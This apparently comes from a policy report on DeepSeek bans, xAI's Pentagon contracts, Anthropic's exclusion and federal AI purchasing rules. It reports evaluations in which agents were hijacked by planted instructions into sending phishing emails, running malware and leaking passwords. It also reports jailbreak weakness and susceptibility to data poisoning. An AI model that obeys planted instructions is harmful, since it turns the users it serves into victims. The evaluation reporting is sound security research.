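
| Restriction | Data that China could reach | Flaws in the app or its security | Harmful or biased output | No outside safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data authority | Yes | No | No | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | No | No | No |
| Australia | Yes | No | No | No |
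| South Korea's privacy regulator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Virginia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Czech Republic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US Homeland Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

DHS explained the data concerns most fully. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives cyber and intelligence agencies broad power to access private companies' systems. Users give the company personal information when they open an account, and may also let it track their devices. Anything a federal employee types could therefore reach Chinese intelligence and, combined with public data, reveal something about American officials or programs. CyberScoop notes that some of these concerns also apply to American chatbots, since every chatbot collects prompts. The difference is which government can demand them. FedScoop also cited a US official who told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military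 and intelligence services, a concern that testing the model could not resolve.

Good evidence supported the complaints about the app. DHS cited research by the security company NowSecure, which reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and used an outdated cipher with a key built into the app. A few days earlier, another company, Wiz, had found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories that was open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. DHS also said the models themselves may contain malware, which is more speculative. A file of model weights is mostly numbers, but a developer could train a model to write insecure code in certain situations. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China,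 such as Tibet, but it didn't establish that anyone had intended this.

Only Virginia and DHS mentioned the model's output. According to MeriTalk, DHS warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* reports that Virginia's governor cited studies showing that DeepSeek was vulnerable to jailbreaking and failed to block harmful prompts. He probably had in mind a test Cisco published less than two weeks earlier, in which R1 refused none of 50 harmful requests.

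The last column contains only "No". Virginia came closest, but its governor objected to results that outsiders had already obtained, not to DeepSeek's failure to seek tests. In the theory of disclosure described in the previous section, buyers punish a seller for silence. The governments instead reacted to what they knew about the company and, in Virginia, to a bad test result.

Outsiders can look for safety problems in an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Cisco's researchers tested R1 within days of its release. The developer of a closed model can restrict testers' access or forbid certain tests in its terms of service, so a developer that avoids external testing can hide less if its model's weights are open.

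### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek at the end of September 2025, after the White House directed it in the AI Action Plan to study Chinese models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The evaluation did not cover DeepSeek's phone app or data handling.

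The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. DeepSeek's low prices were also less of an advantage than they seemed. CAISI calculated that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. A model with lower prices can cost more to use if it takes more attempts or writes longer answers.

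The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Besides the jailbreaking test, in which R1-0528 did far worse than the American models, CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an AI agent doing an ordinary task, such as handling someone's email, encounters planted instructions to do something else. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. This risk matters to any agency that wants an agent to read incoming mail, wherever the model comes from.

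CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. This finding is meaningful, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The result would be more convincing if testers from a third country had replicated it.

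In May 2026 CAISI published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put the model about eight months behind the leading American models. This one mostly measured capability and cost.

The bans of early 2025 and the Czech ban in July can't have relied on CAISI's work, because CAISI hadn't yet published anything about DeepSeek. Congress's December restriction and the American orders of 2026 came after it had. Bot Mutiny mentions that the DHS order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and NowSecure's analysis. That list isn't complete, and the order's sentence about biased and harmful content resembles CAISI's findings, so DHS may well have used them too. They would still be a small part of an order that is mostly about Chinese servers and Chinese law.

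### Would outside testing have averted a ban?

In the notation of the previous section, the relevant quantity is pN − pT, the amount by which testing lowers the chance of a loss. If DeepSeek had given R1 to British or American testers a month before its release, fixed what they found and published a good report, Virginia's governor could not have cited jailbreaking. He could still have cited the unencrypted data and the Chinese government's access to it. Taiwan, Australia and Italy could have cited all the same reasons, because none of them involved the model's behavior.

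Kaspersky's history supports this. After the 2017 directive, the company offered its source code for independent review, opened a transparency center in Zurich, and moved data processing for many customers to Switzerland. These steps provided far more openness than a few weeks of model testing would. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department still prohibited sales of its software to anyone in the country, concluding that nothing short of a ban would address the risk from a company subject to Russian control.

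Testing might have prevented or delayed some bans in marginal cases, such as a state that was copying its neighbors. Much of the alarm of early 2025 came from faults that a competent security audit would have caught, like the exposed database, and governments banned DeepSeek within two weeks of hearing about it. With fewer embarrassing reports, some officials might have waited or settled for advice to staff. But this would have required audits of the app and its servers, because external testing of a frontier model's knowledge of chemistry or its tendency to deceive wouldn't have found any of these problems.

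South Korea's suspension of new downloads of the DeepSeek app is the best example of a penalty that the company could remove by complying. New downloads stopped on February 15, 2025, after DeepSeek acknowledged that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law when it launched. The country's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to firms in China and the United States without asking for consent. The company had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. DeepSeek stopped transferring prompts, let users keep their prompts out of training, and published a privacy policy for Korea. Downloads resumed on April 28.

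The penalty worked as it should. The regulator said what was wrong, DeepSeek could fix it at a modest cost, and the restriction ended once it had. In Italy, by contrast, DeepSeek first denied that the regulator had any authority over it, and the regulator blocked it two days after first questioning the company. DeepSeek later cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which had opened an investigation because the company didn't warn users clearly enough that its models make things up. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, and the authority closed the case around the start of 2026 without a fine.

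Neither regulator asked for an external safety test. These cases are evidence that DeepSeek responds when a regulator makes a specific demand and the company wants to operate in that market. They suggest that a government could get DeepSeek to accept safety testing by making it a condition of market access, which no government outside China seems to have tried. The South Korean ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, and the regulator's approval did not oblige them to lift those blocks.

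For the American orders, I would put pN − pT at a few percentage points at most.

 That is a guess, but the location of the servers alone was probably enough for DHS.

### What the bans cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek directly lost very little government business. It had no known federal contract, and its app is free. In June 2025, the Department of Agriculture told FedScoop that it knew of one attempt to open DeepSeek since January. A former White House official described an informal check on whether agencies were using the technology, and nothing significant came of it.

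DeepSeek's paid service is so cheap that even heavy federal use wouldn't have earned it much. If 10,000 officials had each used a million tokens a month (a token is a word or a piece of one), they would have used 120 billion tokens a year. At about $0.42 per million tokens, DeepSeek's price for generated text in late 2025, the ban would have cost it roughly $50,000 a year. L in the inequality is therefore close to zero here, and avoiding the ban would have been a poor reason to test, even if testing were certain to prevent it.

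Losses among ordinary users could be larger, but they are hard to find in the usage figures. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, when most of the bans were imposed. On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many different models, DeepSeek's models handled about 14 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, more than those of any other open-weight developer. DeepSeek might have grown even faster without the bans, but nobody has a good estimate of how much faster.

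DeepSeek lost most of its daily users in South Korea before the regulator suspended downloads, so the ban could easily be blamed for a drop it did not cause. The analytics company IGAWorks counted about 192,000 daily users on January 28, 2025, and about 75,000 on February 1, two weeks before the suspension. Either curiosity had worn off, or the news about privacy had put people off, or both.

In estimates published in January 2026, Microsoft put DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at about 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but found little use in North America or Europe. Bans and strong local competitors may both have contributed to its low share there. The countries where DeepSeek does best are often those where American chatbots are unavailable.

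### Copies on other companies' servers

A ban on DeepSeek's own service also leaves the open-weight copies in circulation. On January 29, 2025, the same week the Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek, Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalog and said smaller versions would run directly on Windows laptops with AI chips. Microsoft said it had first put R1 through its own safety evaluations. In May its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that Microsoft didn't let its employees use DeepSeek's app because of the data going to China and the risk of propaganda. The two decisions are consistent because a copy on Microsoft's servers doesn't send anything to China. Hosting the model this way removes the main reason for the bans but doesn't fix its weak resistance to jailbreaking.

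DeepSeek earns little or nothing from these copies because R1's license allows free commercial use, but they spread its reputation and make developers familiar with its models. They also shift the cost of a ban to other companies. When an agency removes a third-party product built on DeepSeek, the American company that sold it loses the sale. This is the main complaint of *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (Li, 2026), published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*. A Chinese state publication has every reason to emphasize American losses, but the complaint is plausible because a startup that chose DeepSeek to save money now has to pay for another model or give up its federal customers.

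DeepSeek hardly changed course. Engadget reported in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* that the company released a new model, V4.1-Flash-1017, a few days before the order became public.

### The rivals the order leaves out

DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer DHS named. According to CyberScoop, the same officials have also worried about Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on a large scale by training on the models' output. Chinese law gives the state the same power over all six companies. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen without breaking the DHS order, although other rules, including new General Services Administration contract terms, might prevent this.

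DHS may have started with the most famous company and could name the others later. Diplomacy may also have played a part. *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (Newsquawk, June 2026) carried a report from unnamed sources that Washington was delaying a wider blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If so, a Chinese developer's chance of a ban depends partly on the state of trade talks, which it can't influence by testing its models.

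Beijing treated the DHS order as political from the start. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues" and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. The objection is partly fair, since the order is based on risks common to Chinese developers but applies to just one of them, which looks selective. But it doesn't address the worry about data. China could reduce that worry by limiting its agencies' access to what foreign users type. DeepSeek could also reduce it by storing those users' data outside China, though Kaspersky's experience suggests that this might not be enough for Washington.

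## xAI's federal contracts

Unlike DeepSeek, which had no known federal contract to lose when governments began banning it, xAI has won several federal deals since July 2025, including a Pentagon award and access to the Pentagon's classified systems. For most of that time, xAI had published little evidence of external safety testing. Federal agencies ran some tests of Grok themselves, and at least one reportedly found serious problems, but the Pentagon continued with Grok. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which had disclosed much more outside testing, over a disagreement about how the military could use Anthropic's models.

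### The deals and the money

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200m each with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for military work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). OpenAI had signed first, on June 17, according to FedScoop's *Elon Musk's Grok is now working with the US government*. xAI launched a product line called Grok for Government on July 14. It said that any federal agency could now buy its products through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole government.

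About a week before the announcement, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. xAI had apologized only days before the announcement.

The $200m is the most the Pentagon can spend under the contract, and it may spend far less. When it signed with OpenAI, it committed about $2m at the start, or 1% of the maximum, according to the contract notice. The July announcement gave no such figure for xAI, so the $200m does not show how much the company has received.

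The next deal, in September 2025, was a OneGov agreement, in which GSA negotiates one price for the whole government. It lets each agency buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027, according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*. OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered their models for $1. The deal brings xAI almost no revenue, so the company presumably hopes officials will get used to Grok and their agencies will pay a normal price after March 2027.

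In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials promised Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon afterward, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

The Pentagon signed an agreement in February 2026 giving Grok access to classified systems, according to *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked for a copy of the agreement.

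Grok finally became available on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, the same day as ChatGPT. Its supplier is listed there as Starshield AI, after the brand that Musk's SpaceX uses for government customers. By then, more than 1.7 million of the more than 3 million eligible people had used the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

| Date | Step | Sum | Testing on the public record |
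|---|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | Pentagon contract to develop AI agents | Ceiling of $200m | None announced |
| September 2025 | OneGov agreement for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | A GSA official said its safety team had tested Grok 4, which met its guidelines |
| December 2025 | Pentagon promises Grok on GenAI.mil | None given | None announced |
| February 2026 | Agreement on classified systems | Not public | An NSA review reportedly found security concerns that other models didn't raise |
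| August 31, 2026 | Grok goes live on GenAI.mil | None given | Security clearance for sensitive unclassified data |

### What the agencies tested

The Pentagon cited no safety test of Grok when it announced the July 2025 award. A few days earlier, programmers at GSA, a different agency, had been discussing on GitHub whether to add Grok to a testing sandbox for a separate project. xAI had just released Grok 4 without a system card, so Pentagon officials couldn't have read one. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. However, OpenAI's award was for prototypes, and if xAI's was too, officials may have planned to test Grok under the contract.

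GSA has the best claim to have tested Grok before offering it. An official told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met GSA's guidelines. Grok 4 had been public for about two months when the OneGov agreement was made, so this was a buyer's check on a released product, not external pre-deployment testing. The check could still have kept a bad model out of government offices. Its value depends on what the guidelines required, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the assessment.

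The most worrying findings became public in early 2026. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026) cited press reports that a classified National Security Agency (NSA) review had found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't raise. She wrote that GSA had raised concerns too. People who reviewed the model for the government told the *Wall Street Journal*, which she quotes, that Grok was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

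An intelligence service might corrupt a chatbot's answers by flooding the internet with false reports about a port, so that an officer who later asks about the port gets the false version. Grok may be especially exposed because Musk has invited X users to help train it, and some responded with conspiracy theories. Linking this to the reviewers' reasons is a guess, since those reasons aren't public.

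According to the same reports, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI circulated memos warning about Grok's safety and later stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought in the rush to adopt AI. Warren's letter also mentions that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations leaked into Google's search results, and that Grok generated sexual images that winter.

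Most of this evidence is secondhand. Warren opposes the administration and relied on newspapers, and nobody outside the government can check a classified review. But the reports are fairly specific, naming the agency and saying that it compared Grok with rival models.

GSA approved Grok 4 in 2025 and was later among the agencies raising concerns, which is harder to explain. The safety team may have tested for bias and accuracy at first, while the later concerns were about security, or it may have run harder tests the second time. Warren asked the Pentagon for a summary of GSA's concerns, which suggests that she hadn't seen the analysis either.

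She also asked in her letter whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, which she said was typical for everything else it buys. She asked for answers by March 30, 2026, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published any.

Some testing did precede the August 2026 launch. Grok and ChatGPT had both cleared Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorization for systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data. Impact Levels rate the security of the cloud systems that hold the data. They don't measure whether a chatbot gives accurate answers or resists planted instructions, so a model could do badly on both and still run on a Level 5 system. xAI had also signed its testing agreement with CAISI, but only in May 2026, about three months after the Pentagon agreed to put Grok on classified systems.

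### The advocacy groups' complaint

In August 2025, a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to bar Grok from government use. After GSA signed the OneGov agreement anyway, the coalition asked OMB to suspend Grok until officials had fully determined whether it complied with federal rules. It also wanted GSA to publish its assessment and OMB to explain to Congress how the contract fit the administration's standards.

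The groups based their legal argument on Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to keep "woke AI" out of government. The order calls for models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the groups argued that Grok, which had praised Hitler, met neither requirement. They also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who told senators that a model that wasn't truth-seeking or accurate would violate the order. Kratsios was answering a general question about a hypothetical model, so the groups overstated his answer when they presented it as a verdict on Grok.

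GSA and OMB didn't respond to FedScoop before publication. xAI's press address sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." Edward Forst, the nominee to run GSA, told senators that he had played no part in the decision and was open to looking into it. The Pentagon's public comments have mostly addressed other subjects. When Vincent asked about the August 2026 launch, an official talked about moving at "wartime speed" and not depending on one supplier.

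The groups criticizing Grok wanted the government to test the product it was buying and publish the result. They didn't ask that xAI let independent testers examine Grok before release. Any penalty would therefore have been for failing the government's test or breaking a purchasing rule, not for avoiding external testing.

### Why the government kept buying

One explanation is that agencies don't value outside tests. xAI's Pentagon contract had the same ceiling as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had let CAISI and private evaluators examine their models. If officials had cared about outside testing, they might have given xAI a smaller award or made testing a condition. Officials also agreed to put Grok on classified systems before xAI had signed with CAISI.

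But agencies do take some kinds of vetting seriously. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Such clearances mainly concern who owns and runs a company and how it protects secrets. The government's system for investigating suppliers seems much better developed than its system for investigating how their models behave.

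Agencies may also care less about a supplier's outside tests because they run their own. This shrinks pN − pT in the earlier inequality, because the buyer finds many of the same faults whether or not the supplier had outside tests. GSA's test of Grok 4 fits this explanation. The NSA's review fits it badly, since an agency's own tests can replace a supplier's only if a bad result has consequences.

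The Pentagon may have made xAI fix the problems privately, a possibility Warren asked about. Grok's wait from December 2025 to August 2026 is weak evidence of this, because ChatGPT's wait was just as long and both went live on the same day.

Warren stresses political ties as the explanation for the contract. Musk spent the first months of 2025 leading the administration's effort to cut spending, with access to sensitive contracting and national security data. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him while he worked for the government, and whether his cost-cutting team had reviewed it. xAI was a late arrival with little record of government work, which is consistent with favoritism.

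A fast-moving market would also look like this, and the rest of the evidence is mixed. Albon points out that the award came after Musk and Trump had fallen out in public and Trump had threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Officials might have chosen xAI before the quarrel. But three competitors received the same ceiling, including Anthropic, which had no special ties to the White House. Musk's connections could explain xAI's award but not the other three.

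The government says it contracted with xAI because it wanted several suppliers. The Pentagon said that adding Grok to GenAI.mil would help in "eliminating vendor lock", where a customer can't easily leave a supplier because its work depends on that supplier's product. There are only a handful of American frontier developers, so a buyer that wants several will be reluctant to reject one over a short system card. This explains the July 2025 awards and the OneGov agreements quite well, but not what happened next, because a department mainly worried about relying on too few suppliers would have tried hard to keep Anthropic.

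By early 2026 the Pentagon cared most about its suppliers' terms of use. On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When Anthropic refused the clause, he told its executives that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. xAI's classified agreement came about six weeks after his order and presumably contained the clause.

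The Pentagon probably gave xAI a contract because it wanted several suppliers, and Musk's connections may have helped. xAI probably got onto the classified systems because it was willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Nothing in this sequence suggests that xAI would have won more from the Pentagon by doing more outside testing.

### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon

Anthropic was an established military supplier by 2025. It says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, where it has worked since June 2024. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for sensitive unclassified work up to Impact Level 5, which Grok reached 14 months later. The $200m contract followed in July and a OneGov agreement in August. By then, CAISI had had an agreement to test Anthropic's models for a year. The California court found that the Pentagon hadn't identified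 any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two: the military couldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on the government's version of Claude and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon was using it.

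Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email for three months. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The California court later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

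Amodei refused on February 26. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

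External testing played no part in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, except perhaps indirectly. Amodei told the Pentagon that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On that account, the company had learned from its own training and testing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose human targets, and it wrote that limit into its contract. A developer that knew less about its model would have had less reason to insist on the limit. This explains only part of the dispute, because Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on moral as well as technical grounds.

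Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier of something it depends on keeps control over its lawful uses, though he accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor to use Claude in Pentagon work.

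### Two laws, two courts

The government excluded Anthropic under two laws at once, so Anthropic had to sue twice. The first suit concerned a section of FASCSA that lets the head of a single department keep a supplier out of that department's purchases. Against DeepSeek, the government used a different part of that act, which works through the interagency council. The second suit concerned section 3252 of Title 10, the War Department's own exclusion law. That law is supposed to shield such decisions from challenge, but the California court reviewed this one anyway.

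| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a product | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | DC Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Set aside | In force |

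In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She described the government's evidence as slim. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, then backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the argument that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

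The DC Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the ruling relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break the company's terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

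The refusals are weak evidence. They appear to be the ones the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered in 2025, when it was using the commercial version of Claude and not the government version. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and she had no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied.

The court's definition could also apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and outside testers often recommend stronger refusals. On the court's reading, that training also "manipulates" the product, although the government would still have to find that the training endangers national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would now be a supply chain risk too.

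MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials from administrations of both parties warned that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Their concern is plausible, particularly for a company that depends on military contracts. A developer that expects trouble over its safeguards may also be less eager to bring in outside testers, who might recommend more of them.

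On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full DC Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Requests for full-court rehearing usually fail, but the split with the California court and Henderson's dissent improve the odds.

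The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions the court in California described, so he may have meant Anthropic's terms before it dropped most of them.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

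The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, worth up to $200m over two years. Losing military contractors as customers could cost Anthropic more. These contractors may have to look for Claude and report it, as they do with DeepSeek. Some will presumably stop using Claude entirely, because that is simpler than proving to an auditor that no one used it on a prohibited project.

Anthropic has described the damage differently to its customers and in court. On March 5, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected because the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. In court, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC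 v. United States Department of War*. Both could be true if a few very large customers were at risk, but Anthropic also had good reason to reassure customers and to emphasize the harm in court. In April, the DC Circuit refused to suspend the designation and called the threatened harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company.

Investors apparently weren't very alarmed either. Anthropic raised $81.3bn when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the largest sum any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The lost contract was worth at most about a quarter of 1% of that. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day and gave up much of the gain before trading opened the next morning. Michael's interview didn't help, but new shares often fall after their first day, so it is hard to attribute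 the drop to him.

The government also never fully stopped using Claude. The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and officials have discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. The government calls Anthropic a security risk but still wants to work with it, so the penalty is milder than the label suggests.

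### What two cases can prove

xAI won the Pentagon award and the classified agreement before it had signed with CAISI, so a developer does not always have to accept external pre-deployment testing to win federal business. The government excluded Anthropic despite its good record of outside testing, which shows that such a record does not always protect a supplier in a dispute with the government about something else.

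Neither case shows that testing hurts a developer. Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models, and the company still has its Pentagon business. Four developers won awards in July 2025, and the Pentagon later expelled one of them. That developer differed from the other three in refusing to allow all lawful uses, not in how much outside testing it accepted.

The cases also can't rule out a small penalty for abstention, though they are evidence against a large one. xAI had four federal successes: the Pentagon award, the OneGov agreement, the classified agreement and the place on GenAI.mil. If abstention had given each an independent 50% chance of failing, xAI would have won all four only about 6% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would have done so about 66% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence against a large penalty, because many of the same officials made several of the decisions,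 and nobody outside the government knows which deals xAI sought and didn't get.

Comparing xAI with OpenAI is more informative than comparing it with Anthropic, because xAI and OpenAI both presumably accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI has disclosed more about its outside testing than xAI has, yet ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil on the same day with the same clearance. OpenAI won its first Pentagon contract four weeks before xAI did, but officials had reportedly been considering other companies for months before they considered xAI, which explains the gap at least as well as testing does. Any further benefit to OpenAI from outside testing would appear in how much the Pentagon spends on each product, which the launch announcements didn't disclose.

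## What federal purchasing rules require of AI suppliers

The Pentagon and GSA could buy Grok without asking for an outside safety test because no purchasing rule required one. The rules are much longer now but still don't require one. They mainly cover documents, government data and prompt notice of problems, and leave safety testing to the agencies.

### The budget office's memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". In line with that view, the memos put few new burdens on suppliers.

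M-25-21 requires agencies, not suppliers, to test an AI system and assess its likely effects before using it for a "high-impact" purpose, such as deciding who receives a benefit. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the memo as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. M-25-22 directs agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and encourages them to buy American AI.

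On December 11, 2025, OMB director Vought (2025) issued a third memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It carries out Executive Order 14319, the "woke AI" order that advocacy groups had cited against Grok, and requires agencies to write two principles into every new contract for a large language model. The first, truth-seeking, means the model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means the developer shouldn't build partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

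To check this, an agency has to ask each supplier for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Vought writes in his memo that model cards often summarize a model's training, known risks and benchmark scores. He doesn't tell agencies which risks a card must cover or who should have run the tests, so a developer can meet the requirement with a card that reports only its own results. xAI released its Grok 4 card late, but still months before the memo.

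An agency that wants more information can ask how the developer trained the model, what its filters block, whether any training took place abroad, and how the model scored on bias tests. The supplier runs these tests itself. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for allowing this and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her first complaint is strong because a developer that writes its own questions about politics has a lot of control over how biased its model looks. As for existing contracts, agencies have to amend them only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

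The memo does give agencies some power over suppliers. Under its terms, agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. They may also use a supplier's disclosures to compare bids if they announce this in advance. An agency could use the disclosures to favor suppliers with good outside tests, though Vought doesn't suggest it.

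The memo doesn't cover national security systems, so it didn't apply when the Pentagon agreed two months later to put Grok on classified systems. It also doesn't require documents for a model that an agency obtains under a free, open-source license, although the agency should still check the model before using it. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### FedRAMP

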